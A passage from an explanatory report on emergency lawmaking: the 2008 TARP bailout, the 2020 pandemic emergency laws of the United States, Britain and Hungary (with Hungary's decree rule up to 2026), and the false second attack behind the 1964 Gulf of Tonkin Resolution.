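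- Companies that took the money had to accept limits on executive pay, including on "golden parachutes", the large payments that executives receive when they leave.
- Companies also had to give the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, so that taxpayers would profit if the companies recovered.
- If TARP had lost money after five years, the president would have to propose a way to recover it from the financial industry.

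Some of these limits were weaker than they looked. Congress could block the last $350 billion only by passing a resolution within 15 days, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2008) pointed out that the president could veto it, so in practice opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers. The clause on recovering losses required the president to propose a plan, but Congress didn't have to pass it. Barack Obama proposed a fee on large banks in 2010, and Congress never enacted it.

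The Treasury itself included one important limit in its three-page first draft, which would have ended the power to buy assets after two years. The final law set an earlier date, the end of 2009, but let the secretary extend it to October 3, 2010, two years after the signing. The Bush administration had fought to keep sunset clauses out of the PATRIOT Act, but it proposed one here, perhaps because a permanent power to buy private assets would have appalled its own party.

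The negotiators spent most of their time on pay and warrants. Swagel complains that both provisions made the planned purchases harder. The Treasury wanted to hold auctions in which banks would compete to sell similar securities at the lowest price. If each bank also had to hand over warrants on its own shares, the Treasury would be comparing different packages and could no longer see a clear price for the security. Congress held no hearing on the amendments where an auction specialist could have pointed this out.

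### From buying assets to buying shares

The Treasury announced on October 14, eleven days after the signing, that it would use up to $250 billion to buy shares in banks. It had told the banks the day before. The Treasury never carried out the plan to buy bad mortgage securities that Congress and the public had spent two weeks arguing about.

The Treasury had good reasons to switch from buying mortgage securities to buying bank shares. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, each with its own mix of loans. The first test auctions could not take place before December, and at the likely pace of $5 billion to $10 billion a month, the Treasury would have needed two years or more to spend the money. Buying shares was quicker. Jester and colleagues also estimate that a dollar of new capital can support $8 to $12 of lending, compared with the single dollar's worth of securities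 it could buy.

Officials turned rough notes into a finished contract between Thursday, October 9 and Monday, October 13. That Monday, Paulson called the heads of the nine largest US banks to the Treasury and pressed them to accept a government investment. No law allowed him to force them, so he made the terms generous. The Treasury bought preferred shares, which carried almost no voting rights and paid 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. Banks could keep paying dividends to their other shareholders. By late January 2009, the Treasury had invested $194 billion in 317 institutions.

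The switch was legal because the law defined "troubled assets" to include not only mortgages and related securities but also any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve, considered it necessary to buy for the stability of the markets. A share in a healthy bank qualified. Swagel argued in a blog post of September 25 that even the three-page draft allowed such investments, since a share in a company that makes mortgages is a mortgage-related asset. This is a strained reading, but under Section 8 of the draft no court could have rejected it.

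Swagel says firmly that Paulson did not mislead Congress and that buying assets was "absolutely the plan". Paulson disliked government ownership of banks on principle. Swagel also argues that Congress would never have approved a request to buy shares, because House Republicans would have called it nationalisation and Democrats would not have passed it without Republican support.

Jester and colleagues complicate this defence, because they doubted the asset plan from the beginning and so thought it important to get broad authority in the bill. Between the two House votes, they and Bernanke told Paulson that the crisis would probably require buying shares. Paulson agreed, and told the president so. He may well have been sincere on September 18, but when the House voted on his asset plan on October 3, he no longer expected it to be enough.

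The broad wording let the Treasury correct a poor plan within days, without going back to a Congress that had already rejected the bailout once. The change also undid part of the bargain with members who cared about homeowners. They had won a section requiring the Treasury to help prevent foreclosures on the mortgages it bought, but the Treasury bought bank shares instead, so it had no mortgages that the section could cover.

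In December 2008 a bill to lend money to General Motors and Chrysler failed in the Senate. Eight days later Bush announced that he would lend the carmakers up to $17.4 billion from TARP. He used a law passed for the banks to make loans that Congress had not approved.

Treasury had asked Congress for money for one purpose and spent it on another, which created distrust. By early November, Swagel recalls, Treasury officials seriously doubted that Congress would release the second $350 billion, and they knew they could not do the same thing again. When Bush requested the money in January 2009, on behalf of the incoming Obama administration, a resolution to block it failed in the Senate by only 52 votes to 42. Even a weak check had made officials plan how they would explain themselves. Their explanations did not satisfy the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which was still asking in its April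 report, six months after the law passed, what the Treasury's strategy was.

### Who gained

The banks gained from the terms. In September 2008, the investor Warren Buffett had put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs on much stricter conditions than the Treasury demanded a few weeks later. The oversight panel estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for investments worth about $176 billion. Swagel accepts that the Treasury overpaid compared with Buffett, but says it did so deliberately, so that banks that weren't desperate would take the money too. Otherwise, taking it would have marked a bank as desperate.

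In *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (2010), Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi found that House members who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bailout, after accounting for members' ideology and the make-up of their districts. The most conservative members responded less, both to donors and to their own voters' interests.

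This pattern fits a vote in which members had little time to form their own views and relied on people they knew. It does not prove that the money bought votes, because financial firms may give to politicians who already agree with them, and controls for ideology can only partly correct for that. The industry's support was also not enough to pass the bill on September 29.

In *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied which banks got the money. The Treasury did not publish the names of banks it turned down, so they collected the information by hand for more than 500 publicly traded banks. About 416 of these had applied, and 329 had won approval. The economists could therefore compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones, rather than with banks that may never have wanted the money.

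Banks with political connections were more likely to win approval than similar banks without them, and connections helped weak banks most. An early version of the study, from 2009, found that a bank was 31% more likely to get funds if one of its executives sat on the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank, and 26% more likely if its local representative sat on a House committee that dealt with finance.

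The government's investments in connected banks later performed worse than its investments in the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that connected banks were simply better in ways that regulators could see and researchers could not. The study covers the second stage of the crisis response, when officials distributed money under powers that Congress had already granted. Congressional oversight was weakest at this stage because nobody voted on individual banks.

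### The end of the programme

The Obama administration used the extension that the law allowed, and the Treasury's power to make new commitments ended on October 3, 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, had already cut TARP's limit from $700 billion to $475 billion and stopped the Treasury from reusing repaid money.

The Treasury eventually paid out about $444 billion. It put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion, including dividends and the proceeds of its warrants. It lost money on the carmakers and on TARP's share of the AIG rescue, and it spent more than $30 billion, which it never expected to recover, on help for homeowners. Payments ended in 2023. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, put the net cost at about $31 billion, compared with the $356 billion it had expected in March 2009.

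Taxpayers took a large risk for little compensation, even though the final cost was small. The banks could repay partly because other agencies were also supporting them. On the day Paulson met the nine bankers, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, agreed to guarantee new bank debt. The extra interest that banks charged one another for short loans, a measure of fear among bankers, fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to about 1 point after the two announcements, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from TARP alone.

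The ratchet effect is easier to find in the measures surrounding TARP than in TARP itself, whose spending power ended on schedule. The higher limit on deposit insurance, which the Senate added to win votes, was supposed to last until the end of 2009. Congress extended it and then made it permanent in 2010. The bailout law also forbade the Treasury to use its 1934 fund to guarantee money market funds again, but Congress temporarily lifted that ban in the next crisis, in March 2020.

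In its final report in March 2011, the oversight panel credited TARP with helping to stop the panic, more by showing that the government would do whatever it took to prevent a collapse than through the money. The panel also saw lasting harm in this, since large banks and their lenders could now expect another rescue. Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general, agreed that TARP had helped to avert a collapse but judged that it had failed homeowners. The Obama administration had promised that its main mortgage programme would help three to four million families keep their homes, but by the start of 2011 about half a million had a permanent reduction in their payments.

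## Pandemic emergency laws in the United States, Britain and Hungary

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020. By the end of the month, the United States, Britain and Hungary had each passed a major emergency law. All three bills reached their legislatures on March 19 or 20, which allows an unusually close comparison of how different institutions responded to the same shock.

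| | United States | Britain | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | CARES Act | Coronavirus Act 2020 | Act XII of 2020 |
| Bill introduced | March 19 | March 19 | March 20 |
| Became law | March 27 | March 25 | March 30 |
| Days since March 11 | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Final vote | Senate 96 to 0, House by voice | No recorded vote | 137 to 53 |
| Main content | About $2 trillion in aid | Extra powers and lighter duties for public bodies | Government may override laws by decree |
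| Time limit | Different dates for different programmes | Two years, with a vote every six months | None |

Congress mainly provided money, because state governors ordered most of the American lockdowns, while the British and Hungarian laws mainly gave their governments powers. Hungary's government waited longest for its law and gained the most power from it, so speed does not explain the other differences between the laws.

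### Why the governments hurried

In mid-March 2020, infections in Britain were doubling about every three or four days. At that rate, a week's delay leaves three to five times as many people infected. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded from modelling in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Few legislative delays have been estimated to cause so many deaths, though the figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without an order.

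Economic aid was urgent too. About 3.3 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the week ending March 21, almost five times the previous record. Legislators also had reason to keep meetings short, because a crowded chamber could spread the virus.

Ingibjörg Sólrún Gísladóttir, the human rights chief at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, criticized the Hungarian law but agreed that states had to act swiftly and might need extraordinary measures (Gorondi, 2020, *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date*). She objected to emergencies that last longer than necessary.

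However, governments could impose the most urgent restrictions without new laws. Hungary's government had already closed schools and borders, and its decree limiting when people could leave home took effect two days before parliament voted. British ministers imposed their lockdown under a 1984 act. The public health argument therefore strongly supports quick restrictions and quick aid, but it has little bearing on whether a new power should have an end date.

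### The CARES Act: eight days and $2 trillion

Congress had already passed two smaller coronavirus laws in March 2020, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Summary of COVID-19 (Coronavirus) Stimulus Legislation* (2020). On March 19, Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, introduced the *Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act* (2020) with six Republican cosponsors. President Trump signed the final version eight days later.

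The law sent most Americans up to $1,200 each, at a total cost of roughly $250 billion, according to Law360 (2020). It offered small businesses $349 billion in loans that they would not have to repay if they kept their staff. It also gave the Treasury $500 billion to lend to large companies and to support lending by the Federal Reserve. The Structured Finance Association's *Senate Passes CARES Act* calls the law's $2 trillion cost the largest in US history. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that the law would add only about $1.7 trillion to the deficit, because it expected borrowers to repay much of the lending.

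Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats but needed 60 votes to move the bill forward. Democrats refused on March 22 and again on March 23. They objected most to the Treasury's $500 billion, which the Republican draft would have let it hand out with little oversight, while keeping the names of recipients secret for up to six months. After two more days of bargaining among McConnell, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, the Democrats had won several changes:

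- An extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits would last four months instead of three.
- People too poor to owe income tax would get the full payment. The first draft had offered some of them only half.
- State, local and tribal governments would get $150 billion.
- Companies controlled by the president, the vice president, cabinet members, members of Congress or their close relatives could not receive the Treasury's loans.
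- Three bodies would watch over the spending.

The opposition gained more here than it had in the 2008 bailout after the House's first vote. It could block the bill, and the leaders had not yet committed to a text. The Senate majority also wanted the aid badly enough to make concessions to get it.

The negotiators announced a deal early on March 25. According to the Structured Finance Association, they spent most of the day settling the remaining differences and correcting drafting errors. The Senate voted late that evening, so senators could have had the final text, about 880 pages, for no more than a few hours. As in 2008, leaders put the text into an existing House bill, this time one to repeal a tax on expensive health insurance plans, according to its title as read in the Congressional Record.

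Before the final vote, senators considered one amendment, from the Nebraska Republican Ben Sasse. The extra $600 would give some people more than they had earned at work, so Sasse and several colleagues wanted to cap benefits at a worker's former wage. The amendment failed by 48 votes to 48, short of the 60 it needed. Supporters of the flat sum answered that it could begin sooner, because the states' old computer systems could not calculate a separate amount for each person in time.

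In the House, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, demanded a recorded vote. Leaders had called members back to Washington in case someone did this, and enough were present to defeat it. The House then approved $2 trillion in spending by voice vote, which leaves no record of how individual members voted.

### Old business in the CARES Act

Some parts of the CARES Act had little to do with the virus. It corrected a drafting mistake in the 2017 tax law that had kept shops and restaurants from deducting the cost of renovations quickly. Retailers had lobbied for two years for the correction, which Congress backdated to 2018. The Act also rewrote the rules for medicines sold without a prescription, including sunscreens. The Senate had passed a bill on the same subject in December 2019, before the pandemic. Other sections extended funding for programmes that teach teenagers sexual abstinence.

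A larger tax change let business owners set more of their losses against other income. Supporters presented it as a quick way to get cash to struggling firms, which was partly true, but it also covered losses from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. Congress's tax analysts estimated that more than 80% of the benefit in 2020 would go to people earning over $1 million a year.

### Three overseers with different weaknesses

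According to Democracy in Action, a website that archives American political documents, two new bodies provided "a measure of oversight". Congress modeled a third, the Congressional Oversight Commission, on the panel it had created for the bank bailout.

| Body | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery | Audit and investigate the Treasury's loans, and demand documents by subpoena | Stop a loan, or start work before the Senate confirmed an inspector |
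| Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, made up of agencies' inspectors general | Coordinate audits, issue subpoenas and publish data on spending | Stop payments, or protect its own chair from removal |
| Congressional Oversight Commission | Hold hearings and publish regular reports on the Treasury and Federal Reserve programmes | Compel anyone to testify or hand over documents |

Trump tested these limits the day he signed the law, saying in a statement that the special inspector general could not complain to Congress about missing information without presidential supervision. Ten days later he replaced Glenn Fine as acting inspector general of the Defense Department, which made Fine ineligible to serve on the accountability committee that his fellow inspectors general had just chosen him to chair. The Senate did not confirm a special inspector general until June, when it approved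 Brian Miller from the White House counsel's office. The congressional commission worked through 2020 without a chair because the leaders of the two chambers did not agree on one.

The time limits worked better. The Treasury's power to make new loans from the $500 billion ended on December 31, 2020, and that month Congress took back $429 billion that the Treasury had not used. Much of the weakness was in the programmes that paid out fastest. The Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated in 2023 that fraudsters may have received more than $200 billion from its pandemic loans, which several laws had funded. The agency said this estimate was far too high. The loans were open to fraud partly because officials had let applicants certify their own eligibility, so that honest businesses would not have to wait weeks for money.

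### The Coronavirus Act: a draft written for influenza

In October 2016 British officials ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. It exposed serious gaps in the country's plans, and afterward officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill for ministers to introduce if needed. That draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill. It was much closer to a finished law than the old proposals the US Justice Department had in 2001 or the memo the US Treasury had in 2008.

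This helps to explain how such a long bill could appear within days. Sinclair counts 102 sections and 29 schedules in the act. The act also shows a drawback of preparing for a particular crisis. According to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, the act aimed to slow the virus, reduce the burden on public bodies and cope with staff shortages. The last two aims reflect what planners expected from influenza, a wave of sickness that would leave hospitals, courts and councils short of people. They had not prepared for months of national lockdown.

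The act let retired doctors and nurses return to work, relaxed councils' duties to provide social care and allowed more court hearings by video. It postponed local elections by a year. It also let police detain people who might be infectious and let ministers ban gatherings. A House of Lords committee pointed out that some of its powers, including those to postpone elections and referendums, had no express link to the coronavirus or any other health emergency.

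The government introduced the bill on Thursday, March 19. The House of Commons took it through every stage on Monday, the Lords debated it on Tuesday and Wednesday, and it became law the same Wednesday. The Institute for Government counts four sitting days, including the day the bill was introduced, but Parliament debated it on only three.

### The two-year limit and the six-month votes

Ministers' draft had a two-year sunset clause and allowed the powers to be extended for six months at a time. The government explained in its analysis that the powers should "remain available for a reasonable length of time", which could mean almost any period. Critics compared this with the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, Britain's general emergency law, under which ministers must renew emergency regulations about once a month. Ministers replied that the older act was for emergencies that leave no time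 to pass a law.

Labour and several Conservative MPs asked for more frequent votes, and the government conceded. Under the amended bill, the Commons would vote every six months on whether to continue the temporary powers. If MPs voted no, the powers would end within 21 days. The Lords would not vote on this, which Dick Newby, the Liberal Democrat leader there, called unprecedented and unacceptable.

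Before the Coronavirus Act passed, the Conservative MP David Davis asked the health secretary whether MPs would be able to remove a single bad power at each review. If they could not, he warned, they would have to accept everything and the review would become a "rubber stamp". The COVID-19 Review Observatory's *October 2021 CVRO Briefing on Six Month Review of the Coronavirus Act* (2021) quotes his question from the debate.

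His prediction was accurate. The Commons renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote that October. The government published its one-year report on the act only three days before the second vote. A cross-party committee of MPs later complained that MPs could object to any part of the act only by voting down all of it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act*. The committee also criticised the government for not explaining why it chose a two-year limit for the act.

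The reviews did have some effect beyond the votes themselves. Ministers had to report every two months on the powers they were using, and before each vote they gave up some that they could not justify keeping. Most of the remaining temporary powers ended on schedule in March 2022. Ministers extended a few, mainly on courts and sick pay, for up to six months. Parliament later made the wider use of video in courts permanent, a small ratchet effect that many lawyers welcomed.

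### Lockdown under a 1984 law

The most drastic British restrictions did not depend on the Coronavirus Act. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on March 23, two days before the act became law. On March 26 the health secretary made it legally binding in England through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. The regulations closed businesses, banned gatherings of more than two people and made it a crime to leave home without a reasonable excuse.

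The 1984 act, as amended in 2008, already let ministers put urgent regulations into force at once and ask Parliament to approve them within 28 days. Days when Parliament was in recess did not count, and it had just gone into recess. MPs first debated the lockdown rules on May 4, more than five weeks after they took effect.

Ministers used this procedure repeatedly over the next two years, often publishing new rules hours before they took effect. Ronan Cormacain, a specialist in legislation, told a UK parliamentary hearing that the Coronavirus Act had "relatively good mechanisms" for later scrutiny, but that there was little equivalent for the regulations that imposed the lockdown. Opponents had therefore focused on the Coronavirus Act, the less important of the two. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the 1984 act allowed a national lockdown, although critics had argued that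 Parliament meant it only for infected people and premises.

Confusion between the two laws also led to people being wrongly charged. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act's powers over potentially infectious people and found that all of them were wrong, mostly because police had used the act against healthy people who had broken the lockdown rules.

### Hungary: a law without an end date

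On March 11, 2020, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger," a form of state of emergency under Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law. The declaration let the government issue emergency decrees on a fixed list of subjects. Each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend it, so that members would know what they were approving.

The bill of March 20 removed both limits. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) let the government use decrees to suspend acts of parliament, depart from them and take "other extraordinary measures". It also gave parliament's consent in advance to extending every such decree, including future ones, until the state of danger was over. Only the government could declare the state of danger over, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), a human rights group,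 explains.

The act required measures to be necessary and proportionate to the fight against the epidemic and its effects, kept the Constitutional Court open, and let parliament withdraw its consent at any time. But by-elections and referendums could not take place until the emergency ended. Under a permanent change to the criminal code, anyone who publicly spread false or distorted claims that could obstruct the emergency response faced up to five years in prison.

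Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies had the two-thirds majority needed to pass the law, but they wanted to vote on it within days, which required the consent of four-fifths of the members. The opposition refused on March 23, delaying the vote by a week. According to Portfolio's *Opposition parties block rushed vote on 'Lex Covid'* (2020), the Socialists offered to support the powers if they expired after 90 days, and another party wanted a review every 15 days.

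Orbán said that the situation would certainly be worse in 90 days, so the limit made no sense. He also told the opposition that parliament could revoke the powers whenever it wished: "You can rescind it tomorrow morning". János Áder, the president, defended the law more carefully when he signed it. Index (2020), a Hungarian news site, reported him as saying that the powers were conditional rather than indefinite, because they served only to fight the epidemic and would end with it.

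Both men described the text correctly, but parliament could revoke the powers only if Orbán's own party turned against him. With an expiry date, the government would have had to ask parliament to renew them. The government could have set a date without knowing how long the pandemic would last, because the opposition had offered extensions. The need for speed cannot explain the refusal either, because accepting the offer would probably have given the government the law a week sooner.

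Hungary's parliament passed the act on March 30 by 137 votes to 53, and it took effect the next day. The minority in Congress had rewritten parts of the American bill, and the British government had made a concession to its critics. The Hungarian opposition could not block the bill and won only a week's delay.

### The repeal of June 2020

The government ended the state of danger on June 18, after just over three months, and parliament repealed the act. More than 150 emergency decrees lapsed with it. Foreign critics had been wrong to warn that Orbán had made himself a dictator for life. Parliament also kept sitting and passed many ordinary laws, several of which had nothing to do with the virus, although the Helsinki Committee had expected it to go into recess in practice.

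Another law, with more than 400 sections, took effect the same day and restored much of what the repeal removed. One section copied the power to override acts of parliament almost word for word into Hungary's permanent law on disasters, so that it would apply automatically whenever the government declared a state of danger. Other sections created a broader "state of medical crisis", which the government could declare for six months and extend without a vote in parliament. This second regime was weaker because its decrees could not override acts of parliament.

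The law also kept popular measures going, such as a pause on loan repayments, which Budapest Business Journal's *Lawmakers vote to end gov't emergency powers* lists alongside free parking. A member who opposed the new powers had to consider a bill that also helped borrowers. The new offence of spreading false information also remained in force. In May, police had taken two men from their homes over Facebook posts, though neither faced trial.

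When the second wave of infections came, the government declared another state of danger on November 3, 2020. A week later parliament again approved decrees in advance, this time with a limit of 90 days, the same period that Orbán had dismissed in March. The limit made almost no difference, because on February 8, 2021, the day the authorisation ran out, the government ended the state of danger, began a new one and put 70 expiring decrees back into force. Parliament then passed another 90-day authorisation and extended it three times, eventually to the end of May 2022.

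The courts did little to check the government. The Constitutional Court declined to rule on three of the decrees because they had expired before it considered them, so a government that frequently replaced its decrees could avoid review.

### From the pandemic to the war in Ukraine

By the spring of 2022 the pandemic, the legal reason for the emergency, was fading. On May 24 Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger because of a war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country. The government declared one almost immediately, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Orbán had won another two-thirds majority in April and governed for the entire four-year term under emergency powers.

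Hungary's government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees after March 2020, many of them unrelated to the stated emergency, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026). For example, two decrees had no obvious connection with the war in Ukraine, which was the stated emergency by then. One, in 2025, stopped banks from removing cash machines. The other, on February 3, 2026, ordered courts to end lawsuits over money that local governments had to pay to the state, including a case brought by the city of Budapest, whose mayor belonged to the opposition.

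Under a constitutional amendment that took effect in January 2026, the government could override laws only with explicit permission from two-thirds of parliament, and only for a fixed period, as Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect* reports. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called this safeguard "largely illusory" because Fidesz and its allies still held two-thirds of the seats. The decree on lawsuits came a month after the amendment took effect.

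### Hungary after the election of April 2026

Voters, not institutions, ended the arrangement by removing Orbán from office after 16 years. On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Brussels Signal's *Magyar bars Orbán return with eight-year limit on prime ministers* (2026).

Magyar had campaigned against Orbán's system, but one of his first requests was that the outgoing government extend the emergency until May 31. He feared legal chaos because at least 160 emergency decrees were still in force and all would lapse when it ended. They included a subsidised fuel price and a pause on loan payments for farmers whose crops had suffered from frost or drought. The outgoing government refused, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), so the new parliament used its first sitting, on May 9, to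 turn the decrees into ordinary law. The emergency expired a few days later, and Magyar wrote on May 14 that "we are returning to normal life," in a post quoted by European Pravda's *Hungary's Magyar scraps state of emergency introduced by Orbán* (2026).

This is an unusual form of the ratchet effect. The power to rule by decree ended, but many of the measures introduced under it stayed because farmers, drivers and businesses had come to depend on them, and even a government that wanted to remove them needed time.

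The new parliament also kept some of the old methods. In June it raised the number of bills it can rush through in half a year until the end of 2026, from six to 15 under its urgent procedure and from four to 10 under its even faster "exceptional" procedure. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek welcome some of Tisza's constitutional changes but warn that others could set back the restoration of the rule of law.

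Hungary's nationwide "state of crisis caused by mass migration" has been in force since March 2016, despite both governments' promises. In September 2026 Magyar's government extended it to December 31, although the conditions that could justify it do not exist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026).

### How many governments broke democratic standards

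Hungary was not typical. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world, compared governments' behaviour in the first weeks of the pandemic. Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, used information on 142 countries that nearly 30 scholars had collected in early April. The researchers checked each government's response against nine kinds of violation, including:

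- wider executive power with no sunset clause and no oversight
- discrimination against particular groups
- restrictions on the media
- unreasonable limits on the legislature or the courts
- abusive enforcement by police or soldiers

One severe violation put a country in the high-risk group, and a lesser violation put it at medium risk. The researchers then moved a country up one level if its democracy had already declined substantially in the previous ten years. They did not count a postponed election as a violation in itself.

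| Risk of democratic decline, April 2020 | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | 48 |
| Medium | 34 |
| Low | 47 |
| Closed autocracy, with little democracy left to lose | 25 |

By these rules, the 81 countries at low or medium risk had committed no severe violation. That is almost two-thirds of the 129 countries that were not closed autocracies. The number without a severe violation may be slightly higher, because a country already in decline could be rated high-risk for a lesser violation. The 47 low-risk countries had committed no violation of either kind. The groups add up to more than 142, probably because the researchers could identify closed autocracies from older data.

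The index measured risk rather than damage, and it covers only the first weeks. It also combines what governments did in the pandemic with whether their democracies were already in decline. The United States was one of 26 countries that were, so it could not have received a low rating regardless of how Congress wrote the CARES Act. Experts also had to judge whether a violation was severe or less serious.

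The results still suggest that a fast response did not require unlimited power. Lührmann and colleagues name Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as democracies that had contained the virus well by then while keeping their safeguards. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* found in five countries that emergencies often accompany democratic decline, but in the spring of 2020 most elected governments responded to the pandemic without severely breaching democratic standards.

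## The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution: three days and a false report

In August 1964 Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia after reports of two attacks on American ships. The report of the second attack prompted Johnson's request. Unlike the attacks of 2001, the bank failures of 2008 and the pandemic, that attack never happened.

The United States then had about 16,000 military advisers in South Vietnam, which was fighting communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. The US was also running two secret programmes in the Gulf of Tonkin, off the North Vietnamese coast. In one, OPLAN 34A, South Vietnamese commandos raided coastal targets in fast boats. Americans planned the raids and trained the crews but did not go along. In the other, the Desoto patrols, US destroyers sailed along the coast and monitored radio and radar signals. Officials in Washington did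 not expect North Vietnam to connect the two.

### The attack of August 2

On the night of July 30, commandos fired on the island of Hon Me. Over the next few days the destroyer USS Maddox patrolled nearby. On the afternoon of August 2, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased the ship and attacked it in international waters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this attack as beyond doubt. The Maddox and jets from an aircraft carrier damaged all three boats and killed at least four of their sailors, and the Maddox was left with one bullet hole.

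Johnson chose not to retaliate. Intercepted messages showed that North Vietnamese commanders had sent conflicting orders, including a recall, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a local officer might have acted on impulse. Johnson sent a protest note, ordered a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, to join the patrol, and announced that US forces would destroy any future attacker. The commando raids continued, and on the night of August 3 the raiders' boats shelled a radar station.

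### How the second attack was reported

Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), gives the fullest account of what went wrong on August 4 in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. He traces the false report to a message that a US listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted that day. The message told North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations" but named no target. The marines at the post still warned the destroyers of a possible attack.

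The Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long march or, at sea, a voyage. Analysts at a US post in the Philippines translated the same message as an order about refuelling, but they gave their report a lower priority and sent it about two hours after the shooting stopped. The boats were in fact salvaging two of the vessels damaged on August 2.

The crews, expecting an ambush, headed out to sea in the dark. Contacts kept appearing on their radar and vanishing. When one contact seemed to turn away, officers on the Maddox concluded that it had just launched a torpedo, and both ships began to swerve. Sonar operators then reported more than 20 torpedoes. They were hearing their ship's own propellers, whose noise bounced off the rudder whenever the ship turned sharply, so each attempt to dodge a torpedo produced what sounded like another. The Turner Joy fired over 300 rounds, while Navy pilots overhead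 could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

Within an hour of the shooting ending, Captain John Herrick, the patrol's commander, reported that the action left "many doubts", although he still believed there had been an attempted ambush at the start. By then Johnson was close to a decision or had already made one. At lunch in Washington, where it was still August 4, he and his advisers agreed to retaliate, according to *Presidential Decisions*, an internal government history (Wright and Kraemer, 1968).

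As word of the doubts spread, officials looked for confirmation. They found it that afternoon in an NSA translation of another intercepted message, in which North Vietnam seemed to report shooting down two planes and losing two ships. McNamara and the military chiefs listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, and two of them came from this one translation.

Hanyok found that NSA analysts had combined two separate messages. The post in the Philippines had first translated the crucial words as "two comrades", which fitted the casualties of August 2, rather than as two ships. The sender also logged the message while the destroyers were still firing, so it could hardly have been a report on the outcome. Johnson announced the air strikes on television at 11:36 p.m., and Navy planes bombed North Vietnamese boat bases and an oil depot.

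### What Hanyok found in the files

Hanyok's study, published in a classified NSA journal in 2001, drew on interviews, notes from the agency's watch centre, and 122 relevant intercept reports and translations. The NSA had based its official version on only 15 reports and translations. Of the 122, Hanyok identified 59 that concerned the supposed attack of August 4. The NSA's chronology of October 1964, which the agency later used as its source for answering Congress, included six of those 59. All six could be read as signs of North Vietnamese aggression.

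The 53 that the NSA left out, about 90%, showed instead that the North Vietnamese navy was busy with salvage, did not know where the destroyers were, and had told its boats to avoid them. American listeners had picked up attack orders and reports of the Maddox's position on August 2, but heard nothing similar on the night of August 4. Boats from the nearest plausible bases would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, at least 40% above their top speed, to reach the place where the Maddox first detected them.

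Hanyok concluded that no attack took place, and that NSA staff had made "an active effort to make SIGINT fit the claim". SIGINT, or signals intelligence, comes from intercepted communications and radar. He found no forged intercepts and no evidence that the White House had ordered a particular answer. He thought the staff believed the Navy's report and explained away whatever contradicted it. Fewer than ten people were working 12- to 16-hour shifts, so exhaustion might excuse the first mistakes, but it cannot explain the problems in a chronology compiled two months later.

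Hanyok's first conclusion is very well supported, because the pilots' reports, the sonar errors and the intercepts all support it. The second is an inference from what the agency left out. He found no document that explained the choice, and the original Vietnamese text of the crucial message is missing.

### Error or deceit

Few historians still argue that the second attack happened. Even the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply to Hanyok by the agency's policy director, found his case that there was no second attack convincing, though it disputed other parts of his study. Hanyok answered in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). McNamara called the evidence for the attack "unimpeachable" in 1968, but accepted in the 2003 documentary *The Fog of War* that the attack had not happened.

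Accounts differ on what officials knew. Edwin Moïse, who wrote one of the most detailed histories of the incident, judged that the report began as an honest mistake. Prados (2004), in *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later*, argues that Johnson's top aides knew the intercepts were mistaken but welcomed the justification for a vote. The Naval Institute's article goes further and accuses senior officials of distorting facts and deceiving the public.

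Johnson had just declined to use a real attack as a pretext, which is a good reason to doubt that he invented this one. He also ordered no strike after two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters on September 18. The military had prepared another retaliatory strike but first searched for debris and found none.

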